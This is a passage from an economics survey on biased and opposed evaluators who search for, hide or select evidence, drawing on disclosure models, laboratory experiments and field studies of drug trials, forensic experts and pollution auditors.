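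The ability to hide evidence strengthens the case against the single investigator. If he found evidence on both sides, he would suppress one piece to get paid, and once he had found one piece, he would have no reason to look for the other. The advocates have nothing to hide because, as Beniers and colleagues point out, people look only for information they want to supply when search is costly. But this is true of the advocates only because each search in the model can produce evidence for just one side. A drug trial can come out either way, and a company that profits from approval will want to hide a bad result.

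Kartik and colleagues found that a second evaluator makes the first search less. They note that in Dewatripont and Tirole's model, unlike their own, the decision maker can commit to payments that depend on the outcome. An opponent weakens the motive to search in both models. In Dewatripont and Tirole's, an advocate needs a reward of *K*/*x* if he has no opponent, or 2.5*K* if *x* is 0.4. He needs about 4.2*K* if an opponent may cancel his evidence, and the government raises his pay to match. A regulator cannot raise a drug company's stake in approval this way, so the company searches less. The models' comparisons also differ, because Dewatripont and Tirole compare two advocates with one person who must investigate both sides rather than with one advocate.

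Advocates cost the government more if evidence can arrive early. Beniers and colleagues divide the search into two periods. Suppose each reason exists with probability 1/2, and a period of searching finds an existing reason half of the time. If one advocate finds evidence in the first period, the best the other can do is restore the status quo. To keep him searching, the government must pay 6*K* for the status quo and 12*K* for a win. An advocate may then collect 6*K* without finding anything, and each expects to earn 4.25*K* more than his searches cost.

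The government can avoid this by hearing the advocates in turn, as when spending ministries propose budgets and the finance ministry then looks for cuts. The government sets the second advocate's reward after seeing what the first has found. If each searches for one period, neither earns more than his costs, but each side gets only half as much investigation unless the process takes longer.

If the government could pay for evidence directly, it could offer a single investigator *K*/*x* for each piece, and he would do both searches for an average payment of 2*K*. Even so, *Partisan Advocates*, which allows such contracts, finds that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones, especially when each argues one side. In *Brave New Data* (2026), a buyer pays an expert for proof of which of two states is true. If searching is cheap, she does best to reward both kinds of proof equally.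 If it costs more, she may do better to reward only proof of the less likely state, which is harder to find but always changes her decision.

### One published pass out of many tests

When the drug company pays for the tests, it can run several and publish only the best. Suppose a drug that works passes a test 80% of the time, a useless one passes 10% of the time, and the prior probability that the drug works is again 1/2. If the company could run only one test, a published pass raises the regulator's belief that the drug works to 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. If it could run up to ten, a working drug is almost certain to pass at least once, but a useless one has a 65% chance of doing so. A published pass then raises her belief only to 1/1.65, or about 0.61. The same is true if the company commissions ten laboratories and releases one report.

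A regulator who doesn't know about the extra tests would do better to ignore the company. If she reads a pass as the result of a single test and silence as a single failure, her expected loss is 0.269, compared with 0.25 if she gets no advice.

A regulator who knows the limit on the number of tests always learns something, but more tests don't always make her worse off:

| Tests the company runs | Belief after one published pass | Expected loss if it publishes at most one pass | Expected loss if it publishes everything |
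|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.889 | 0.126 | 0.126 |
| 2 | 0.835 | 0.098 | 0.082 |
| 3 | 0.785 | 0.110 | 0.051 |
| 5 | 0.709 | 0.145 | 0.022 |
| 10 | 0.606 | 0.197 | 0.003 |

She learns more from the better of two tests than from a single test. A working drug passes at least one of two tests 96% of the time, so if the company has no pass to show, her belief that the drug works falls to 0.05. With ten tests, the lack of a pass is even stronger evidence against the drug, but most useless drugs also pass at least one.

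Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, give general conditions under which the best results from a larger set are more informative than the same number of random ones. Which is more informative depends on how the measurement errors are distributed. Suppose the company runs ten tests of the drug's effect and shows only the highest measurement. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the highest measurement is on average 1.54 too high, but its standard deviation is only 0.59. The regulator can subtract 1.54 and get a better estimate than one random test would give her. If the errors instead follow an exponential distribution with the same standard deviation, which has a longer upper tail, the highest measurement has a standard deviation of 1.24, compared with 1 for a random one, so selection makes her estimate worse.

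Di Tillio and colleagues prove that, for a single published result with this kind of additive error, more selection always helps if −log *F* is log-concave and always harms if −log *F* is log-convex, where *F* is the cumulative distribution of the error. Selection makes no difference only if the error follows a Gumbel distribution, which describes extreme values. The best of an enormous number of tests would eventually reveal the true effect if errors were normal, but never if they were exponential.

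The argument extends to researchers who interfere with a controlled trial. Suppose a researcher knows how well each patient would do without the new treatment and gives it to the healthiest, leaving the least healthy as the control group. An evaluator who understands this can learn more than she would from a randomised trial, if the errors follow a suitable distribution. But she must know how many patients the researcher chose from and how health varies among them, and the simplest version of the model assumes that the treatment helps everybody equally.

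### When the number of tests is known

If a regulator knows that the company ran exactly ten tests and lets it publish as many results as it likes, she can count every missing result as a failure. Unraveling is then complete, and her loss is 0.003. Selection therefore harms her only if there is a limit on how much the company can show or she is unsure how many tests it ran.

Suppose the company is equally likely to have been able to run one test or ten, and only the company knows which. The regulator's belief after a published pass is now 0.71, which gives too little credit to a company that passed its only test and too much to one that needed ten tries. Not knowing the limit raises her expected loss from an average of 0.162 to 0.176.

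A public register could help her even if it showed only the number of tests. Suppose the company keeps testing until its first pass, up to a limit of ten tests. Her belief is then 0.89 if the pass comes on the first test, 0.64 if it comes on the second and 0.28 if it comes on the third. The register reduces her expected loss from 0.197 to 0.088.

The company may prefer such a register too. Henry (2009), in *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results*, studies a biased researcher who chooses how much research to do and then reports selectively. The researcher is strictly worse off if the decision maker cannot see how much research he did. She expects a certain amount and treats anything missing as bad news, so he has to do at least that much, and in equilibrium he discloses everything he finds.

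Suspicion of silence creates this pressure, just as it made the lone company search in the previous section. In the test example, if the regulator expects one test and the company secretly runs none, her belief falls to 0.18, whereas it would stay at 0.5 if she could see that no test had been run.

Henry finds that the extra research can benefit society, in which case a law requiring researchers to disclose all results can reduce welfare. Penalties for hiding evidence had a similar drawback in the models of costly search. A disclosure law is more attractive in the cases Henry identifies where the researcher does withhold evidence.

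#### Asking for more than one pass

The regulator can also protect herself by demanding several favourable results. In *Strategic private experimentation*, Felgenhauer and Schulte (2014) model an agent who runs imperfect tests one after another, unobserved, and can hide the bad results. He can still persuade the decision maker if the tests are accurate enough and he shows enough favourable results. But if he can show only a limited number and has too much at stake, he cannot persuade her.

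In a simplified version, the company already knows whether its drug works and can run as many tests as it likes. Approval is worth as much to it as the cost of 50 tests. A working drug needs 1.25 tests for each pass on average, and a useless one needs ten. If the regulator demands six passes, a working drug needs 7.5 tests on average and a useless one needs 60, which cost more than approval is worth, so only companies with working drugs will try. If the regulator has time to read only four results, a useless drug needs 40 tests on average to get four passes. Testing it is then worthwhile, so the regulator can't use four passes to tell a working drug from a useless one.

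*Bayesian persuasion with private experimentation* (Felgenhauer and Loerke, 2017) also lets the sender design the tests. Private testing persuades the decision maker less often than public testing but gives her better information. Suppose half of all drugs work, and she approves a drug if she thinks it is at least 80% likely to work. With public testing, the company can choose a test that every working drug passes and a quarter of useless ones also pass. A pass raises her belief to exactly 80%, so she approves 62.5% of drugs but is no better off than if she had approved none. If the company could repeat this test in secret, a pass would no longer convince her, and the company would have to offer stronger evidence. In this model, higher stakes for the sender lead to better decisions, the opposite of what can happen when the number of results he can show is limited.

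#### Delegating the tests to the sponsor

Reading evidence also takes time and money. Di Tillio and colleagues show that an evaluator who must spend time or money on each result may do better to let a biased researcher choose a single result than to examine random ones. This requires that testing takes the researcher very little time or money and that the errors have a thin upper tail, as normally distributed errors do. He then runs a great many tests because she cannot see how many. She expects this and corrects for it, after which the best result is very accurate.

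The evaluator may even want to prevent full disclosure. If the researcher can submit every result, unraveling leads him to do so, and she bears the cost of reading them all. If she commits to looking at only one result, he bears more of the cost. French examiners use similar selection when they let candidates for teaching posts choose between two subjects drawn at random. This choice can make the exam more or less informative.

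### A rival who can test as often

Now suppose a rival manufacturer who wants the drug to fail can run as many free, separate tests as the company and publish at most one failure. If each side has one test, the rival lowers the regulator's expected loss from 0.126 to 0.082. If each side has ten, he lowers it only from 0.197 to 0.188. A working drug will usually fail at least one of ten tests, and a useless one will usually pass at least one, so in 77% of cases the regulator sees one pass and one failure, which leaves her belief at 0.58. If she instead limited the company to two tests and heard from nobody else, her expected loss would be 0.098, about half the loss with ten tests on each side.

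A rival advocate is more useful if each side can publish everything that suits it. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) studies an institution that divides opportunities to present evidence between two advocates who want to move a decision in opposite directions. Suppose four fifths of all findings support a decision of 4 and one fifth support 9, so the average is 5. The audience averages the findings it sees. An advocate who wants a high decision publishes only the 9s, and if nobody opposes him, the audience settles on 9. An opponent with the same number of findings to choose from publishes the 4s. If each has many findings, the audience sees about four 4s for every 9, and the average returns to about 5.

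The two advocates have equal opportunities but do not speak equally often. If the institution gave each the same amount of published evidence, the average would be 6.5. A regulator who sees one pass and one failure has the same problem because she cannot tell which result was rarer.

### Experts who sell their advice

Some biased experts sell their advice to the people they hope to influence instead of working for a sponsor. *Markets for (concealable) information* (Michelucci and Miettinen, 2026) studies experts who sometimes receive evidence and care about both profit and influence. Buyers want to choose correctly between two actions, but they lean towards one or the other to different degrees. If these leanings are spread evenly, a monopolist has no incentive to filter his evidence, even if he is biased.

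In the running example, the trial is available 80% of the time and right 90% of the time. Suppose buyers share the same estimate of the probability that the drug works, and each supports the drug if that probability exceeds a personal threshold. If the thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of buyers who support the drug equals that probability, which averages 0.5 whether or not the expert hides bad results. Hiding them therefore gains him no support on average and makes his advice less valuable to buyers.

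If the buyers' thresholds are not spread evenly, filtering can increase the expert's influence. Suppose every buyer supports the drug unless the belief falls below 0.2. An open expert lowers it to 0.1 in 40% of cases and loses their support. An expert who hides bad results never lowers it below 0.233, so he keeps their support. But his advice can then never change their decision, so they have no reason to pay for it. Michelucci and Miettinen find that the best filter depends on whether buyers are mostly moderate or polarised. An expert who needs a majority also gives up some profit to improve his chance of getting one.

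When two experts sell information, what people buy depends on the experts' biases and the quality of their evidence. As buyers' preferences change, the total amount of information bought can rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. If the experts have no interest in influence and disclose truthfully, buyers in any equilibrium purchase from both or from neither. Competition between biased experts therefore doesn't guarantee that buyers will hear both sides.

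### Reputation and published interests

An expert who hopes to be hired again has a reason to show evidence, because finding it is a sign of ability. Bourjade and Jullien (2011), in *The Roles of Reputation and Transparency on the Behavior of Biased Experts*, study this motive in settings such as the FDA's advisory committees, whose members often also consult for drug companies. The regulator will approve a drug unless she sees evidence against it. The expert gains from approval and can hide bad results, but he also cares about making the right decision and appearing competent.

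Suppose an able expert finds evidence 90% of the time, a less able one finds it 50% of the time, and the two types are equally common. An expert who reports evidence is able with probability 0.64. If experts never hide evidence, one who reports nothing is able with probability 0.17, so silence lowers his reputation by 0.48 compared with reporting. If experts hide half of what they find, silence is a weaker sign of incompetence and lowers his reputation by only 0.22, so each expert has more reason to hide evidence when others do.

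For this reason, publishing an expert's interests doesn't always help. Suppose half of the experts hide nothing and half hide 50% of what they find. If nobody knows who is biased, the penalty for silence is 0.30 for every expert. If the regulator publishes their interests, the penalty rises to 0.48 for the honest experts but falls to 0.22 for the biased ones, the only ones who need an incentive to disclose. Bourjade and Jullien find that the overall effect depends on how bias is distributed among experts, but that the regulator should always publish who the expert was and what he reported.

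In their model, both experts see the same evidence when they are informed. If reports are public, adding a second expert makes the first more willing to report. Hiding evidence is less likely to change the decision, because the second expert may reveal it anyway, but hiding it still damages the first expert's reputation. If reports are secret, the market cannot tell which expert supplied the decisive evidence. An expert who hides it may then share the credit, so adding a second expert makes the first hide more. Consulting the experts one after the other reveals less evidence than consulting them together if reports are public, but more if they are secret.

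Publishing an expert's bias can do harm even if he has no reputation to protect. Li and Liu (2022), in *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest*, consider an expert who wants a decision higher or lower than the right one. If the decision maker knows the direction of his bias, his silence makes her move her decision away from the average, which is a mistake when he had no evidence. Li and Liu find that publishing the bias hurts her if the bias is small and the expert is unlikely to be informed, and helps her otherwise.

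Suppose the right decision is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the expert knows it with probability 0.8, and he is equally likely to lean either way. Publishing the direction of his bias raises the expected loss from 0.0188 to 0.0201 if the bias is 0.1, but lowers it from 0.050 to 0.032 if the bias is 0.25. The loss falls in the second case because a strongly biased expert has much more to hide, and being suspected makes him reveal more of it.

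Another option is to publish how many experts on a panel lean each way, without naming them. *Anonymous Accountability* (Lukyanov and Salakhov, 2026) compares this with publishing every expert's interests and with publishing none. Each expert must file a signed report for one side, so nobody can stay silent, but he may report what suits his interests instead of what his evidence supports. Reporting against his interests leaves him personally worse off. The auditor publishes any information about the panel's interests only after all reports are in, and the truth eventually becomes known.

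For a given set of reports, a regulator learns exactly as much about the truth from knowing how many experts lean each way as from knowing which way each expert leans. Suppose two experts lean in opposite directions, and one reports that a drug is safe while the other reports that it is unsafe. Either both followed their interests or both went against them. The two reports cancel out in both cases, so the regulator loses nothing by not knowing who leans which way.

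The count gives experts a stronger incentive to follow their evidence than either naming their interests or keeping them secret. In large panels where almost everyone follows his interests, an expert who goes against them gains four times as much reputation under secrecy as when interests are named, and five times as much under the count. If the public knows an expert's interests, it excuses a mistaken report as the predictable result of his bias. Secrecy removes this excuse. The count also lets the public notice when the reports don't match the panel's interests, which gives more credit to members who may have gone against their own.

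For some levels of career concern, only the count can sustain an equilibrium of the kind Lukyanov and Salakhov study in which any experts follow evidence against their interests. But there is also an equilibrium in which no experts do so, and the range of career concern that Lukyanov and Salakhov identify requires experts to be right less than about 72% of the time on average. The count also cannot restore anonymity if outsiders already know who works for whom.

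## Laboratory experiments with people

The case for a single biased evaluator depends on the regulator treating a company's silence as bad news, the company expecting her to, and each evaluator responding to what a second one might reveal. Researchers have tested parts of this by paying volunteers to play simplified versions of the games.

### How people read silence

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested unraveling in a game with one sender (the evaluator) and one receiver (the decision maker). Senders showed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended closely on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were correct on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of missing information, at least without repeated feedback.

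*Disclosure of information under competition* (Sheth, 2019) built on the same design with 173 participants, mostly undergraduates, at the University of Nottingham. In the one-sender treatment, a computer gives the sender a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. He can show it or send a blank message, but cannot lie. The receiver then guesses the number. She earns more the closer her guess is, and he earns more the higher it is. They play 30 rounds with changing partners and no feedback. Everyone knows the sender has a number, so in theory he should show anything above 1, and she should treat a blank as a 1.

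Senders showed only 58% of their numbers. The hidden numbers averaged 1.85, but receivers who saw a blank guessed 2.29 on average. With no information, the best guess would be the average number, 3. Seeing a blank should therefore have lowered receivers' guesses by 1.15, but it lowered them by 0.71, about 62% of the right amount.

This made it profitable to hide a 2. At the average guess, a sender with a 2 earned about 29 points by hiding it and 17 by showing it, and senders hid three quarters of their 2s. They also hid 29% of their 3s, which cost them money.

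Receivers' beliefs about senders explain only part of this trust, because receivers did not fully act on those beliefs. Sheth asked receivers how often they thought senders revealed each number. Their answers implied a guess of 1.99 after a blank, fairly close to the true average, but their actual guesses were 0.3 higher than their beliefs implied.

### What over-trust does to the case for one evaluator

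In the models where evidence is costly to find, a lone company searches hard because the regulator will draw an unfavourable conclusion if it reports nothing. A regulator who draws no conclusion from silence loses this advantage and does better with two opposed evaluators. Sheth's receivers were more sceptical of silence than that regulator but less sceptical than an ideal Bayesian, so whether the argument for a single evaluator applies to them depends on how much scepticism it requires.

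Return to the example in which trials are right 90% of the time, hiding a result carries a penalty of 0.1, and full search costs 0.125. Suppose that silence moves the regulator's belief by only a fraction of the amount that Bayes's rule requires, and that the evaluators know this. The results are:

| Share of the correct inference she draws from silence | Search by lone company | Expected loss | Search by each of two opponents | Expected loss |
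|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.202 | 0.60 | 0.144 |
| 40% | 0.82 | 0.155 | 0.65 | 0.133 |
| 62% | 1 | 0.102 | 0.68 | 0.127 |
| All | 1 | 0.090 | 0.72 | 0.118 |

If the regulator draws 62% of the correct inference from silence, the figure from Sheth's one-sender treatment, the lone company is still clearly better than the opposed pair. It searches fully, as it would for a perfectly sceptical regulator, but it now hides every bad result. When it reports nothing, she believes the drug has a 0.25 chance of working, although the correct figure is only 0.1. This mistake raises her loss from 0.090 to 0.102. The opposed pair does better than the lone company only when she draws a little less than half of the correct inference.

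So moderate over-trust weakens the case for a single evaluator but doesn't overturn it, at least with these numbers. The margin is not large, though, and 62% is an average over people who differ. It also comes from a game in which everyone knew the sender had something to show. A regulator who can't tell whether a company ran a trial may be more willing to excuse its silence, because the company may have no results to report.

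Over-trust matters less when the company's chance of having evidence is fixed. In the original example, where that chance is 0.8, a regulator who hears only from the company and draws 62% of the correct inference has a loss of 0.150, compared with 0.143 for one who draws the full inference.

### Senders who compete for the receiver's choice

Sheth's other treatment adds a second sender with a number of his own. The receiver guesses both numbers and names the sender she prefers. The computer picks that sender with 75% probability and the other with 25%, and only the sender it picks earns anything. Both senders want high guesses, so they compete but are not biased in opposite directions. They resemble two companies selling different drugs more than a company and a critic arguing about the same drug.

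Competition made senders show more, especially in the middle of the range:

| Number | Shown by a lone sender | Shown by competing senders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 9% |
| 2 | 25% | 41% |
| 3 | 71% | 85% |
| 4 | 91% | 98% |
| 5 | 97% | 98% |

Receivers almost always preferred a sender who showed his number to one who sent a blank, which changed the incentives for a sender with a 2. If his rival sent a blank, showing the 2 gave him a 75% chance of a low payoff, while hiding it gave him a 50% chance of a higher one. At the average guess, each choice was worth about 13 points, so the large gain from hiding had almost disappeared.

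Receivers did not become more sceptical. Their average guess after a blank was 2.23, hardly lower than before, although the hidden numbers now averaged only 1.62. They guessed about the same whether or not the other sender had shown his number, though Sheth had expected a blank to look more suspicious next to a number. Receivers with two senders still earned more than those with one. Part of this gain came from being able to favour the sender who disclosed, and without that part the gain is only marginally significant (p = 0.054).

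Milgrom and Roberts argued that competition can make up for a decision maker's lack of sophistication. It did here, though by a different mechanism, because neither sender could expose the other's number. The result may also depend on the market. Sheth cites an auction experiment by Penczynski and Zhang in which competition made sellers disclose more, but buyers didn't adjust their bids for selective disclosure and were no better off.

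### Opposed senders who can lie

In *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets*, Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari (2024) had a computer draw a number between −100 and 100, usually fairly close to zero, and show it to two senders. A decision maker had to guess whether the number was positive or negative. One sender earned 800 points more if the decision maker guessed positive, and the other earned 800 more if the guess was negative. In one treatment only the first sender reported to the decision maker, and in the other both did. Senders could lie but could not stay silent, and they lost about 8 points for each unit of distance between their report and the truth. The participants were 192 students at the University of Trento, who played 30 rounds online.

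The experiment tests whether rivals who both know everything will keep each other honest. Theory gives no clear prediction because, with one sender or two, the game has equilibria in which the decision maker always guesses correctly and others in which she does much worse.

The receiver guessed correctly 72.2% of the time with one sender and 74.0% with two, and the statistical analysis found that competition did not significantly help her. When the two reports had the same sign, she was right 95% of the time. When the signs differed, which happened in just under half of the rounds, she was right 49% of the time, no better than chance. The senders had no proof with which to settle a disagreement, unlike the rivals in Milgrom and Roberts's model.

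With one sender, a decision maker who always believed the sign of the report would have been right about 78% of the time, which is better than both results. The lone sender reported a positive number 95% of the time when the number was positive and 39% of the time when it was negative. In this game, people often erred by trusting a biased sender too little. When the first sender had an opponent, he lied about the sign more often, 46% of the time when the number was negative.

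Competition had different effects in hard and easy cases, which the averages don't show. The estimates of Albertazzi and colleagues imply that it lowered the share of correct guesses by about 6 percentage points when the number was close to zero and raised it by about 7 when the number was 25 away from zero. The first figure is imprecise, but the difference in effect between close and distant numbers is statistically significant. Senders lose little by lying about the sign when the number is near zero and more when it is further away, so a second sender seems to help most when the facts already discourage lying.

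Competition also raised spending on lies, from 86 points per round for the lone sender to 182 for the two opponents together, and reduced the three players' total earnings. Xu and Suen's opposed evaluators together also spent slightly more than the lone one, but on searching for evidence rather than on lying.

Earlier experiments with several senders give mixed results, according to Albertazzi and colleagues. When lying cost nothing and the question had only one dimension, two studies found that a second expert did not improve decisions. Another study found that a second expert did improve them when the question had several dimensions. In theory, each expert can then be honest about the part where he and the decision maker agree. In a market experiment where lying was costly, competition led sellers to lie more often and made buyers more credulous.

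### Opposed senders who choose the test

In Wu and Ye (2021), *Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment*, senders choose a test but cannot hide its result or lie about it. A box holds three red balls and seven blue ones, and the receiver must guess the colour of a ball drawn at random. The sender wants her to guess red. He can choose a perfect test, no test, or a slanted test that gives a red result for every red ball and for a fifth of blue balls. The receiver sees both his choice and the result.

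A lone sender should choose the slanted test. It reports red 44% of the time, and a red report means a 68% chance that the ball is red, which is enough for the receiver to guess red. In the other treatment, a second sender, who wants her to guess blue, sees the first test and its result and can respond with a test slanted the other way. If the first test was slanted, this response persuades her to guess blue so often that the first sender would have done better with the perfect test. In theory, then, she always learns the truth. Either sender can reveal everything by himself, which is close to what Gentzkow and Kamenica's result requires.

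The participants were undergraduates at the University of Arizona, 92 in the version with one sender and 105 in the version with two. Adding an opposing sender raised the share of correct guesses from 86% to 93%, which halved the errors but fell short of full revelation. First senders went from choosing the slanted test in 66% of rounds to 48%. They went from choosing the perfect test in 25% of rounds to 34%, but this change was not statistically significant. In the remaining rounds they offered no test.

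Wu and Ye attribute 73% of the gain in information to the second sender's own tests and 27% to the change in the first sender's behaviour. When they left out first senders who had repeatedly chosen no test near the end, and who may not have understood the game, the split was even.

The threat of an opponent was weaker than in theory because the other players made mistakes. After a slanted test had reported red, the second sender chose his best reply only 56% of the time, and 14% of the time he offered no test. When two slanted tests disagreed, the receiver made the better guess 77% of the time. As a result, first senders earned about the same from the slanted test as from the perfect one. The receivers' improvement may also be partly due to higher pay, since a correct guess earned them 70 points with two senders and 50 with one.

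The second sender in Arizona brought new evidence, while the one in Trento could only give his own version of a fact the first sender had already reported. This may explain much of the difference between the two experiments, though another difference is that the Trento senders could lie. The explanation fits the models in which showing evidence is free and each side has its own evidence, because in those models a second evaluator helps only by adding evidence.

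### Advocates against neutral investigators

Psychologists and legal scholars have used experiments to compare court procedures since the 1970s. In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (1973), Lind, Thibaut and Walker had law students play attorneys who could pay for facts about a case. Some were advocates for one of two opposing parties, and others were neutral investigators for the court. When the early facts went against their client, advocates searched harder than neutral investigators did. Because the weaker side made this extra effort, the evidence presented to the decision maker made the case look closer than it was.

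Xu and Suen's evaluators choose how hard to search before they see any evidence, so they cannot react to a bad start. The experiment suggests that this leaves out a real motive, because a company whose first trial failed may have more reason to run another than one whose first trial succeeded. But the students' results do not show that the motive requires an opponent. Like Dewatripont and Tirole, Lind and his colleagues compared two advocates with a neutral investigator, and a single advocate with no opponent might have searched just as hard after bad news.

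Block, Parker, Vyborna and Dusek (2000) compared how well inquisitorial and adversarial hearings reveal a fact that one party wants to hide. The judge asked the questions in the inquisitorial hearings, and the parties asked them in the adversarial ones. According to Albertazzi and colleagues, auditors checked for perjury, and a party that embellished or falsified information forfeited its whole potential payoff. Parties could therefore withhold a damaging fact but could not safely lie about it, much as in the disclosure models.

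The inquisitorial hearing revealed the damaging fact more often when only the party it would hurt knew it. The adversarial hearing did better when the opponent also had information about the fact, as Milgrom and Roberts's argument for rivals would suggest. An opponent who knows nothing about a company's failed trial has little to ask about, so a judge who questions both sides may uncover more than the opponent would.

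### Whether people expect evidence to bring others round

The models with costs rely on the theorem that people expect evidence to move someone else's belief, on average, towards their own. *How People Think Others Update Beliefs* (Agranov and Detkova, 2026) tested whether people do expect this.

Researchers recruited 603 Americans online and used twelve true-or-false statements, such as one about what rhino horn is made of. In the main treatment, 202 participants first gave their own probability that a statement was true. They then saw the probability that a group of earlier participants had given, and learned that each member of the group had received a hint that was right either 65% or 90% of the time. Without seeing the hints, they predicted the group's average belief after receiving them.

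Participants who initially agreed with the group to within 5 percentage points expected its average belief to change little, as Bayes's rule requires. Those who disagreed expected the group to move towards them, as the theorem predicts. On average, they thought the gap would shrink by about 12 points with the weaker hint and 17 with the stronger one.

The predicted effects of the two hints differ much less than they should. In the earlier example, Anne gives a drug a 0.5 chance of working and Bob gives it 0.2. By Bayes's rule, she should expect a 65% test to move his estimate by about 2 percentage points and a 90% test to move it by 16. Agranov and Detkova's participants gave substantial weight to a hint's quality only when their own views were very far from the group's. For three politically charged statements, quality made no difference to their predictions.

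Another treatment helps explain this. In it, 198 participants saw the hint that an earlier participant had received and predicted how that person had responded. People in the experiment underreacted to hints themselves, and they expected others' beliefs to stay even closer to 50%. They predicted the direction of each response correctly, but they thought a strong hint would move beliefs little more than a weak one.

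If real evaluators think this way, a second evaluator will affect the first about as the models predict, but how well informed the second one is will matter less than it should. A regulator who adds a poorly informed rival could discourage the company's search, or its costly disclosures, nearly as much as if she had added a well-informed one, and she would get less evidence. This remains a conjecture because nobody in the experiment had evidence to hide or a stake in the verdict.

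### What short games with students leave out

None of these experiments tests Xu and Suen's central comparison between one biased evaluator and two opposed ones, when evaluators must pay to find evidence and can then hide it. Sheth's senders received their numbers for free, the senders in Trento could not stay silent, and those in Arizona could not hide a result. Lind and his colleagues did make students pay for facts, but had no treatment in which a single advocate worked unopposed. The claim that adding an opponent can leave a decision maker worse informed because both sides search less therefore rests on theory.

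Participants also had little time to learn. Sessions lasted about 60 to 90 minutes, and average earnings ranged from about 12 euros in Trento to 21 dollars in Arizona. Even without feedback, receivers in Sheth's game lowered their guesses after a blank by 0.017 per round, or about half a point over 30 rounds, which is roughly the size of their average error. A regulator who deals with drug companies for years might become much more sceptical than a student in a first session.

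A regulator can learn from experience only if she finds out what silent companies were hiding. Jin and colleagues found that people were not sceptical enough of silence when they lacked repeated feedback, and a regulator may rarely get such feedback about unpublished trials. She may learn from scandals and lawsuits, but these reveal an unrepresentative selection of what companies hide.

The experiments also leave out much of what restrains or tempts an evaluator outside the laboratory. Sheth changed the groups from round to round, as did Albertazzi and colleagues, so that senders could not build a reputation with any one receiver. A company that expects to deal with the same regulator for decades has more to lose from hiding a trial than a student in these experiments, but it also has more to gain from a single approval. The Trento instructions used neutral labels, which avoid stirring up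 feelings about drug companies or lawyers that might make people more suspicious.

Finally, receivers knew from the rules exactly what each sender wanted. A single biased evaluator should work best under this condition, yet receivers still trusted senders too much. Outside the laboratory, decision makers often have to work out an evaluator's interests themselves, and an expert may not recognise how far a client's interests have shaped his own judgement.

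## Field evidence on sponsored evaluators

A sponsor can influence an evaluator by hiring him, paying him, choosing which of his results to publish or controlling what he may say. Researchers have measured such influence on forensic experts, pollution auditors and drug trials, and similar problems have appeared in the evaluation of AI models. This work shows which kinds of influence a decision maker can correct for once she knows who the sponsor is, but none of it compares one biased evaluator with two opposed ones.

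### Experts who lean towards the side that hired them

In American courts, the prosecution and defence often hire their own experts, who then disagree. This may be because lawyers pick experts who already share their view. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie and colleagues (2013) tested whether working for one side also changes an expert's judgement.

Researchers invited 118 experienced psychologists and psychiatrists to a two-day workshop on tests for assessing sexually violent offenders, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*. In exchange, the experts agreed to do paid consulting. Later, 108 of them scored the same four offenders from the same files. The researchers led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence.

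The experts used two standard instruments. The Static-99R mostly counts facts, such as an offender's age and earlier convictions. The Psychopathy Checklist–Revised asks for judgements about traits such as a lack of remorse. Experts who thought they worked for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they worked for the defence, and the gap reached 0.85 of a standard deviation. It was much larger on the more subjective instrument, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*. If scores are normally distributed, a gap of 0.85 means a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score the offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time.

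A court knows which side hired an expert, so it knows the direction of his bias. The size is harder to know, because it varies with the instrument and probably with the expert. Whether an opposing expert helps depends on what the court does with this knowledge. Suppose that experts on the same side differ from one another by a standard deviation of 1, that prosecution experts score 0.425 too high on average, and that defence experts score 0.425 too low. If the court averages the scores it hears, its average squared error is:

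| Experts the court hears | Court ignores the bias | Court subtracts the average bias |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1.18 | 1.00 |
| One from each side | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Two from the same side | 0.68 | 0.50 |

An opposing expert is better than a second one from the same side only if the court fails to correct for bias. Otherwise the gain comes entirely from having a second opinion.

The table assumes that the two sides' experts are biased by equal amounts in opposite directions. The experiment cannot confirm this because it compared them only with each other, not with a neutral group. If defence experts were accurate and prosecution experts scored 0.85 too high, the average of one score from each side would still be 0.425 too high, and a court that assumed the biases cancelled would not notice the error.

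The researchers assigned the experts in the study to sides, and the experts had no way to hide evidence. Real lawyers can consult several experts and call only the most helpful one. A prosecutor who consulted three impartial experts and called the one with the highest score would raise the score by about 0.85 of a standard deviation on average, as much as the largest gap in the experiment. An opposing lawyer can do the same, but neither side can show the court the experts whom the other left out. Requiring each side to name everyone it consulted would expose this selection. If the court drew an expert at random from a list and paid him itself, lawyers could not select him and he would have no side to please.

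Murrie told UVA Health, in *Bias in the courtroom*, that the adversarial process sometimes distorts the truth it is supposed to bring out. The experiment shows that the process distorts the experts' scores. But the experiment had no judge or jury, so it cannot show whether hearing two such experts leaves a court further from the truth than hearing one.

### Auditors who can report false readings

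In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants must have an outside auditor measure their pollution. The plants choose and pay the auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement in a two-year experiment with 473 plants, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

Under the usual system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher. For airborne particles, they reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, while independent measurements showed that 59% did.

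The regulator almost certainly knew which way such auditors leaned, but knowing it helped little. Suppose that every plant the auditors reported as violating the limit was in fact violating it. Of every 100 plants, 59 were in violation, and the auditors reported 7 of them. They reported the other 93 plants as compliant, and 52 of those reports were false. A regulator who knew all this would lower her probability of a violation only from 59% to 56% after a report of compliance. Her expected loss, averaged over all 100 plants and using the squared-error measure of the earlier examples, would fall only from 0.242 to 0.229.

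Unlike the drug company in the disclosure models, the auditors in Gujarat could invent a good result, so almost every plant had one to show. Scepticism helps a decision maker only if an honest evaluator can produce evidence that a dishonest one can't.

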